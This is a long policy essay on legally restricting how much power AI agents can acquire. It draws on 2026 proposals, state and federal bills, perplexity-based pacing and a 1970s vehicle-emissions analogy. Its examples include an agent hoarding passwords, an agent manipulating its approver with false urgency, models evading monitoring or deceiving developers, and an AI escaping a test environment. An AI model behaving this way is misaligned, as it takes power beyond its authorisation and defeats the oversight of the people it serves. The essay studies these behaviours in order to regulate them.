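In March 2024, scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the signers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directly restricts power by stating that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", but it doesn't define "unduly". An agent that opens a credit account to get cheaper chairs has slightly increased its power, and two reasonable inspectors could disagree about whether the increase is undue.

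The Beijing line on copying would forbid any system from being *able* to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This is closer to a limit on capability than on power, because a model could break the rule without making a copy. A power restriction would instead let a developer build a capable model as long as the controls around it prevented unauthorised copying.

IDAIS also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems won't cross the lines. IDAIS's later statement from Venice, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asks developers to demonstrate this to their national authorities. Developers who relied on tests alone would need a very large number of trials. Suppose an agent keeps no password in 10,000 independent trials. Statistically,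 its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so if it does a million jobs a day, it might keep 300 passwords daily. Even that estimate assumes the agent behaves the same way at work as in tests.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) relies mainly on procedures. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess and reduce four risks, including loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Each company writes its own safety framework and sets out the level of risk it considers acceptable. An inspector can check whether the company followed its framework. But a company could follow it and still sell a purchasing agent that keeps passwords, if it judged that this did not create an unacceptable risk of losing control.

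Microsoft came closer to a power restriction in September 2026, when it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a job rather than work around the rules. If none of the permitted suppliers had 200 chairs, the purchasing agent would have to report that it couldn't buy them. It is too early to know how well Microsoft's models will follow the code, because the 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

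OpenAI and Anthropic already publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids models to adopt goals of their own, and its examples include avoiding shutdown and accumulating computing power, credentials or other resources. This rule might not cover a purchasing agent that keeps passwords only because they will make the next order quicker. Anthropic's constitution covers that case better, because it asks Claude not to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways. Both companies use these rules as targets for training, so an inspector would need other evidence to find out whether the models follow them.

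Most of the prominent proposals of 2026 limit something other than AI's power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in his commentary on it, thinks this amounts to having no limits.

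Amodei called for a "speed limit" on the same day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and would now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. These steps limit the pace of development, as AI company staff also proposed in their July statement. The White House accord of September consists mainly of procedures. A developer could comply with all these measures and still sell an agent that keeps the office manager's card number.

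### Perplexity as a yardstick

When a rule's target can't be measured directly, the rule has to use a related measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November 2026. He wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They would promise not to pass a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

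To calculate the score, a tester shows the model a text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a text of *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*.

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's models improved from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, those scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 37% and 45%. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" at roughly 0.68 to 0.7.

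A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, so a compute limit becomes weaker every year, while a perplexity limit would still cover the better models. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity for this reason, though he is unsure that it is the right measure for pacing.

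Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total of 1,040 before dividing by *N*. If the first splits the page into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,600, they score 0.80 and 0.65. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second model and let the first continue. Testers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of test texts.

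On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's perplexity scores and three objections to using them as a limit. One is that perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). It doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code by rewarding good answers. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a broad scale of capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 on that scale, against o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

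He also thinks that a developer could make its model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example. If a model gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. The model then meets any perplexity limit, although it can do almost everything else as well as before. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it much harder to judge a company that had changed its training goal or its tokens for what could be a legitimate reason.

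Kaplan also objects that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on perplexity could therefore push developers towards the training most likely to produce an agent that takes things it shouldn't.

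Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would slow development somewhat and companies could improve the standard later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods and stockpile them. Someone could steal the methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once and catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress in those methods too.

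Even a perfect measure of capability would be a poor basis for a power restriction. Ballast tanks were also a stand-in for what governments cared about, oil in the sea, but the tanks kept seawater away from the oil and so removed most of the reason to dump oil. Changing an agent's perplexity score doesn't change which passwords it has. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, makes the same point about giving an agent the key to an online service, and proposes testing whether the agent respects the limits on its access.

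凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring matters most for a power restriction, because an agent that has it could hide what it has acquired. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would similarly give monitoring quality at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

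### A sample clause

A restriction based mainly on design features might read as follows.

> An agent may obtain, use or keep only the money, accounts, passwords, computing power, copies of itself and help from other agents that its authorisation lists. A named person must sign the authorisation, which must state the task, the items, a spending limit and an end date. Controls that the agent cannot change must block payments above the limit and cancel each password 24 hours after issue. They must also hold any request for an unlisted item until the named person approves it, and let that person stop the agent and everything it has started within one minute. When the task ends, the company running the agent must record everything the agent still controls and take it away.

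Suppose the office manager authorises 200 chairs from three suppliers, with a limit of $30,000 and an end date six weeks away. The agent finds chairs at $140 each and orders them for $28,000. So far the clause has required her to complete only one form. Three weeks later, nine of the chairs arrive with broken arms. The agent needs to log in to the supplier's site to return them, but its password expired the day after it placed the order. It would have needed a new password even to check on the delivery.

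A better clause would let a separate system automatically renew short-lived passwords for only the listed suppliers until the end date. A stolen password would still stop working within a day.

A wholesaler that isn't on her list offers the same chairs at $120, which would save $4,000. The agent has to ask before opening an account there. If the offer ends at midnight and the manager has gone home, the firm loses the saving. The restriction is working as intended when it causes this delay. She could avoid it by authorising one new supplier account in advance, provided the account doesn't offer credit.

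The duty to stop "everything it has started" is too broad, because that includes the agent's contract with the supplier, which nobody can cancel within a minute. The clause should cover every program the agent has started and require a list of any orders and payments still open.

A careless or determined company could get around the clause by starting a new task whenever the agent reaches its spending limit, so the limit should apply to all of a customer's tasks in a month combined. It could also ask customers to sign an authorisation to "manage purchasing" with all suppliers, up to $5 million, until the end of next year. That would satisfy paragraph 2, but because a power restriction allows whatever the task needs, defining the task so broadly would permit almost anything. Large or long authorisations should need a second signature, and the rule should set a maximum that no customer can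 exceed.

The manager might also approve everything without reading it, and probably will if the agent sends her 60 requests a day. An inspector can check the records for this. If the manager approved 99% of requests, most of them within three seconds, the approval step is doing little to restrict the agent.

Influence is harder to control. Suppose the agent finds that the manager approves requests faster when it tells her a price is about to rise, and starts saying so in every request. It has gained influence over her without obtaining anything on the list in paragraph 1, and no spending cap or expiring password will prevent this. The clause also needs a ban on outcomes that forbids an agent to mislead the person who approves its requests or to lobby for wider authority. Inspectors would have to read a sample of the agent's messages and make a judgement, as they would under the Beijing red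 line, but on a much narrower question.

### Size thresholds

Lawmakers often exempt smaller developers by setting a threshold for the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses a threshold of 10^26. Like any compute limit, these thresholds become weaker as training methods improve.

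Lowering the training-compute thresholds would help for a while, but training compute is a poor guide to how much power an agent can acquire. A modest model with a company's bank login can do more damage than a more capable one that can only read catalogues. A power restriction could instead apply to any agent that can spend money, open accounts, hold passwords or start other programs without a person's approval. Agents that can move only small sums could face lighter requirements.

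Exempting small firms brings back part of the competitive penalty. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer that was the only one to restrict its agents lost 20 in sales to its rival. If exempt firms could serve only a quarter of those customers, it would lose 5. That loss might be acceptable if the exemption spared many start-ups the cost of an approval system. But the exempt firms would have a good reason to expand, and their selling point would be that their agents lacked the restriction. The threshold should count a company's subsidiaries together, and the duties should begin soon after a firm crosses it.

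Exemptions for existing products have a similar effect. Large tankers built before 1980 needed only one of the two kinds of equipment, while those built after 1982 needed both, so owners of older ships had less to install. A ship can stay in service for decades, but AI companies replace their models much more often, so a short exemption for models already on sale would do less harm, as long as a developer couldn't keep it by calling each new model an update.

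### Deployers and open-weight models

Deployers often give an agent most of its power. A developer may sell a model that can only write text, which a deployer then connects to a payment system, a mailbox and the staff directory. A rule for developers alone would miss these connections. But in Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule that binds only deployers can lead developers to do less.

Microsoft already divides these duties in its policies. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an internal standard with separate chapters for developers and deployers, and different requirements for models, platforms and applications. Its *AI Code of Conduct* contractually requires customers to put strong technical controls on the decisions and actions of their applications, including those that act autonomously. A statute could divide the work similarly. Developers would have to supply spending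 caps, expiring passwords and a way to stop the system, all switched on by default. Any deployer that added a tool or raised a limit would be responsible for the result.

The rule also needs to address cloud platforms. Hennis (2026) notes in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that Microsoft's draft conduct code covers the models the company makes but not those it hosts for others. A customer who dislikes the restrictions could therefore choose another company's model from the same platform. This gap matters little in a voluntary code for one company's products, but in a uniform mandate it would let customers avoid the restriction without changing platforms.

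Open-weight models are harder to cover because anyone can download and change them. A developer can train such a model to give up passwords after a job, but a user can retrain it to keep them, and the developer can't send an update to a copy it doesn't control. Requirements that depend on the model's training will therefore restrain only users who choose to leave that training in place. Exempting open-weight models altogether would be worse, since a business that wanted an unrestricted purchasing agent could download one.

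The sample clause avoids much of this difficulty because its controls sit outside the model. A bank can enforce a spending limit, and a supplier can cancel a password, whichever model the agent uses. So the rule can bind any business that runs an agent with these permissions, and any cloud company that runs one for it, even if the model was free. The rule won't stop a hobbyist or a criminal with a private server. Developers of open-weight models could still be required to release the controls with the model, so that honest businesses don't have to build their own.

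### Internal use before release

A rule that took effect only when a customer bought a product would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models, because OpenAI was testing them internally. Developers may also give their internal agents more valuable access than any customer would, including access to large amounts of computing power and the parameters of unreleased models.

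Exempting internal use would also leave a large competitive penalty in place, because careful developers in the race model by Han and colleagues lose mainly by being slower. A company that restricted its research agents would fall behind one that didn't, even if both sold equally restricted products. Amodei's 14-day wait applies to internal use, but it only delays using a new model to improve later ones and doesn't limit what the model may acquire afterward.

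The restriction could let a developer give each research agent a fixed amount of computing power and require a person's approval only when the agent needs more, rather than for every experiment. The rule should apply once a company first lets an agent act on systems outside a sealed test, whether or not it ever sells the agent. It should not apply inside the test, where developers need to give an agent dangerous opportunities to see whether it takes them.

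### Military and government users

Governments often exempt their own armed forces from technology rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The arguments for such an exemption are serious. An agent defending a military network may have seconds to respond to an attack, and a commander who has to approve each step could lose the network. Publishing an agent's spending limits or its access to other systems could also help an enemy. Altman and Brockman acknowledge in OpenAI's statement that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

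An exempt user keeps the advantage that the rule takes from everyone else. If one ministry can use agents that freely gather computing power and passwords, other ministries and rival states will want them too. A contractor that builds unrestricted agents for the army also keeps the staff, software and experience to build them for other customers. It could keep developing a product its civilian competitors had to abandon, and would gain the most if the government later relaxed the rule.

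A restriction failure would also be especially dangerous in a military agent, which may have access to weapons or to other countries' networks. The armed forces have their own reasons to want an agent that stays within its orders and stops when told. The case for exempting them is strongest for approval delays and public disclosure, and much weaker for the stop requirement, the ban on unauthorised copies and the list of what an agent still controls when its task ends.

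A narrower exemption could cover a particular use rather than a whole agency, company or model. For example, the army could let a network-defence agent take over any machine on the army's own network without asking each time, but not rent servers elsewhere. An agent that bought chairs for the same army base would still have to follow the ordinary rule. The contractor would have to keep the exempt version separate from its commercial products, and inspectors with security clearance could examine the records in secret.

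## Imposing the restriction by statute

A legislature can impose a power restriction on every developer that sells in its territory. To equalise costs, the law needs a common starting date, the same minimum for everyone, a regulator that can check products, and a sanction larger than the profit from breaking the rule.

In the earlier hypothetical market, restricting an agent costs a developer $5 million a year, and a developer that does it alone also loses $20 million a year in sales. If the law took effect for one developer in January and the other in July, the second could take about $10 million in sales from the first over those six months, and some of those customers would never go back. If the law let each developer set its own restrictions, one that chose spending caps and expiring passwords would lose sales to one that chose a warning label.

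Once both comply, either can gain $25 million a year by secretly dropping the restriction, because it saves the $5 million and wins the $20 million. To deter this, a yearly fine would have to exceed $25 million if the regulator caught every offender, and $100 million if it caught one in four.

### Vehicle emissions

The United States once imposed a common restriction on carmakers. A carmaker that cut emissions on its own would have had to charge more for its cars, while its buyers breathed the same air as everyone else. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, Congress ordered all carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, which are mostly unburnt fuel, by 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year. They also had to cut nitrogen oxides by 90% from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. No carmaker had a car in production that met these limits when the law passed.

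Each limit began with a model year, so it reached every maker's new cars at about the same time. It was the same number of grams per mile for a small import as for a large American sedan, and each company could choose its own equipment to meet it. A maker could not sell a model until the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had certified it. The maker could face a penalty of up to $10,000 for each uncertified car, more than twice the price of an average new car.

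Lee Iacocca of Ford warned in 1970 that the bill could stop car production in 1975. The law allowed a one-year postponement if the technology wasn't ready, and the companies applied for it. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, refused in 1972, but in February 1973 a federal appeals court told him to reconsider. The judges considered a mistaken refusal riskier because it could shut down much of the industry, while a mistaken postponement would do relatively little harm to air quality. Ruckelshaus granted the postponement that April and set looser interim limits. Congress or the EPA put off the full limits again in 1974, 1975 and 1977. Without the 1977 delay, carmakers could not legally have sold the 1978 cars they were about to build.

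| Pollutant | Limit that the 1970 law implied (grams per mile) | Original model year | National limit in 1975 | Model year when the original limit finally applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981, with some waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | 1994, phased in |

Even the interim limits led makers to fit catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust chemically, to most 1975 models. The EPA says new cars are now roughly 99% cleaner than 1970 models for the common pollutants. Total emissions fell more slowly because old cars stayed on the road and Americans drove more. The EPA estimates that road vehicles emitted about 163 million tons of carbon monoxide in 1970 and 68 million in 2000, even though miles driven rose to about two and a half times the 1970 level. Cleaner fuel and later, tougher limits account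 for part of that fall.

Because each delay covered every maker, none lost sales to a dirtier rival. But the delays hurt companies that had prepared. Honda, then a small seller in the United States, had an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter when the EPA tested it in 1972. Its larger rivals got at least five more years to meet them. A developer that builds approval screens and expiring passwords early would run the same risk. A statute could reduce that risk by allowing only short postponements and keeping an interim limit in force throughout.

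The $10,000 penalty was a credible threat against a single maker that didn't comply, but much less credible against all of them at once, because the makers knew that enforcing it would close the industry. A law whose only penalty is to take an AI model off the market would have the same weakness once millions of people depend on the model for work.

Congress designed a more usable sanction for heavy trucks in 1977. A maker whose engines exceed an emissions limit by a modest amount can keep selling them if it pays a charge on each one, and the EPA must set the charge so that it doesn't put compliant makers at a competitive disadvantage. A legislature could similarly charge a developer for every customer whose agent lacks a required control. A charge would suit requirements for spending caps and approval screens, but it would be a poor sanction for an agent that copies itself across the internet,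 because nobody should be able to buy permission for that.

Exhaust is also easier to measure than power. The closest equivalent to a grams-per-mile limit would be a limit on what an agent still controls after a standard set of jobs. An inspector would count its remaining accounts, working passwords and running programs. The law could set how many unauthorised ones are allowed and let developers work out how to meet the limit. Certification tests give companies a reason to cheat, though. Ford paid $7 million in 1973 after its staff had secretly serviced cars during the tests.

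### What AI law requires now

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way for developers to show that they have met these duties.

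The Act also bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. It requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that buys office chairs isn't classed as high-risk. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most of the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

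In the United States, the states have legislated first. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

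Each of these companies must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. It must also publish a report with each new model. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois also requires independent audits.

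These laws cover the risk that a model escapes control. California defines a catastrophic risk as one of serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* notes that the law covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". An agent that keeps a supplier's password has evaded somebody's control in a small way, but the damage falls far short of $1 billion.

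| Duty | Where it applies | Kind of duty | Would it stop a purchasing agent from keeping a password? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and model reports | California, New York, Illinois | Disclosure | No |
| Report serious incidents | All three states and the EU | Disclosure | No |
| Follow the published framework | California, New York, Illinois | Limits behaviour, on terms the company writes | Only if the company promised to stop it |
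| Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU | Limits behaviour, to a level the company judges acceptable | Only if the company counts it as a systemic risk |
| Avoid harmful manipulation | EU | Limits behaviour directly | No |
| Provide human oversight | EU, high-risk systems | Limits design directly | No, because office purchasing isn't high-risk |

New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

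AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a reasonable defence of these laws as a way to learn what companies do. But the laws don't equalise the burden of a power restriction, because each company writes its own framework, and they could even increase the competitive penalty. A developer that promises expiring passwords in its framework can be fined for breaking the promise, while a rival that promises only to "manage access appropriately" runs much less risk of a fine, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

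The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million for each violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations. In the hypothetical market, a developer that gained $25 million a year by dropping its restriction would still have a large net gain after paying several fines.

### The federal bills of 2026

Congress has considered several broader proposals, but none had become law by early December. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a licensed outside organisation every six months to check whether they had complied and whether their safeguards were good enough. Violations could cost $1 million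 a day, or $365 million over a year. That would outweigh the gain from cheating in the hypothetical market even if the regulator caught only one offender in ten.

The draft would also have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said this would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Industry and labour groups also objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

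In July the sponsors revised the part on advanced models and introduced it as a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would have to publish a framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also need licensed assessors to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

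In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Purser still wanted improvements to the text.

For power restrictions, the most useful clause in the bill is probably the one requiring a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days. These could supply the common minimum that the state laws lack. If the regulations required each framework to include spending caps and expiring passwords for agents, every covered developer would have to comply with them, and auditors would check that they did.

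It is uncertain whether the Under Secretary could go that far. The regulations must cover the topics the bill lists for a framework, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and incident response, and most of these concern how a company manages risk. The bill also defines an acceptable level of safety as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A developer could argue that a purchasing agent that hoards passwords easily meets that test. Drafters who want a power restriction should write it into the statute and leave only the details, such as how many hours a password stays valid, to the regulator.

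The bill would at least expose some failures of restriction. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The June draft left out deception. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said that incidents like an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment, reported that week, "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Lori Trahan's office's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*).

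### Who has to go to court

The proposals differ most in how the government could stop a dangerous model, for example if the Commerce Department learned that a newly released agent could copy itself past its developer's controls and could soon do enormous damage.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could quickly suspend or limit the model's development, release or internal use. According to PolicyRisk, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

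*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were working on a similar power in September. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, also wanted a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They had not published any text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests.

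A duty of care would bind every developer of the most advanced models at once, but it sets only a vague minimum. One company might think it requires an approval screen for new accounts, and another might think monitoring is enough. Until a regulator or a court decided which was right, the first company would bear the competitive penalty.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model. It would have to petition a federal court and show that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The copying agent might well qualify,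 but it would presumably stay on sale while the court considered the petition.

Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer objected that the draft made models much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. He also criticised it for letting evaluators certify themselves, with no standards or licences. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, a rule that binds all developers would still restrict them unequally, because a company could choose a lenient auditor. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws had been "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite that part.

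An official who can pull a product on short notice can also use that power to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor, which is a reasonable argument for requiring court approval first. But a judge can guard against this abuse after a short suspension as well as before one, and a model that is copying itself could keep doing so until the hearing.

In the 1970s, carmakers couldn't sell a car model until the EPA had certified it, a stricter rule than any of the three AI proposals. Delay cost the carmaker money, so it had a reason to produce evidence quickly. Under the AI proposals, a developer can sell a model unless the government acts, so it benefits when officials take longer to decide.

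### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for more than his company's leaked draft would provide. In June, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of advanced models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)) and written that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". On 30 November he set out five elements for federal legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

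- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers that include loss of control, and the government could block releases, training runs and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
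- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

His argument for a statute is the same as the one for a hockey helmet rule, with higher stakes. He writes that even if most frontier companies operate safely, one company's defection is enough to endanger the public. He also wants a well-defined process for blocking a model, so that officials can't make the decision arbitrarily or in secret.

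The last two principles concern pacing, and none of the five directly forbids an agent from gathering resources. A power restriction would fit best in the testing requirement. A legislature could say that a model fails the loss-of-control test if, after a standard set of jobs, it still holds money or access that nobody authorised. The rule would then apply to internal use as well.

### State laws and the chances of passage

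A federal statute can either let states impose stricter rules (a floor) or forbid them to (a ceiling). The choice matters to anyone who wants a power restriction soon, because a state might pass one before Congress does.

Under the June draft, a state could probably still require spending caps and expiring passwords for agents in use, because the draft left in place laws on the use of AI. But a state probably could not require developers to train models to give up passwords after a job. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws don't clearly separate development from use, and courts would have to decide where one ends and the other begins.

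The FRONTIER Act would leave states more room to regulate. It would stop them from adding duties for developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but they could still regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. In those three areas the Act would work as a ceiling, although PolicyRisk describes it as a national floor, because a state could not require faster incident reporting than federal law does. A state power restriction appears to fall outside all three areas.

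The 1970 Clean Air Act let California, alone among the states, keep setting stricter limits on car emissions with the EPA's permission. In 1975 California allowed only 0.9 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, compared with 1.5 in the rest of the country, so carmakers had to try tougher controls in one large market first. Congress could give one or two states the same role for AI agents. Developers would then face two standards at most, and the country would learn how much it costs to comply with the stricter one.

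| Proposal | Main mechanism | State laws | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Licensed audits every six months, fines of up to $1 million a day | No state rules on model development for three years | Discussion draft in June; the part on advanced models became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks with a federal minimum, audits, emergency orders | No new state duties for developers in three areas | Referred to House committees on 23 July |
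| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block releases | Federal law would override them | No published text by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Court order to block a model, registered evaluators | No state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reports | Anthropic promised in October to revise it |
| Amodei's principles | Mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, limits on pace | Not among the five principles | Essay published on 30 November |

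LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senate Democrats have called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. An override needs two-thirds of each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful and thought Republicans might now work with Democrats on AI safety. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside his own company. AI legislation does not yet have anything like the support of the 1970 car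 law, which a Republican president signed after the Senate passed its version by 73 votes to none.

### Do large companies want rules that hurt small ones?

When the head of a leading company asks for regulation, people reasonably suspect self-interest. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules meant to control it, and large companies can do this by supporting rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A uniform mandate would remove the competitive penalty for restraint, but it would also put smaller companies at a disadvantage. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million.

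This objection is strongest for costs that don't grow with sales. An approval system costs about as much to design for a thousand customers as for a million. But the delays and lost jobs that a restriction causes grow roughly in proportion to a company's business, so they take a similar share of it from large and small companies.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill would cover only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and leave start-ups alone. Under the June draft, a company with revenue of $100 million would have had to publish reports on its models but not undergo the six-monthly audits. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for those audits, $20 million is 4% of revenue.

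The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold looks much harsher, but the Act also has a spending test, which is a sensible way to separate a well-funded laboratory from a small business. A company at the revenue threshold takes in $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, so it could owe more for compliance than it earns. It would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI in the same period, or about $333 million a year. A $20 million annual compliance cost is 6% of that spending, so the investors who paid for the training can probably pay for the audits too.

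Exempting small companies works less well for a power restriction than for a duty to publish reports. Large companies lose little when a small competitor doesn't publish a safety framework, but a small competitor that is allowed to sell unrestricted purchasing agents can take their customers, which brings back part of the competitive penalty.

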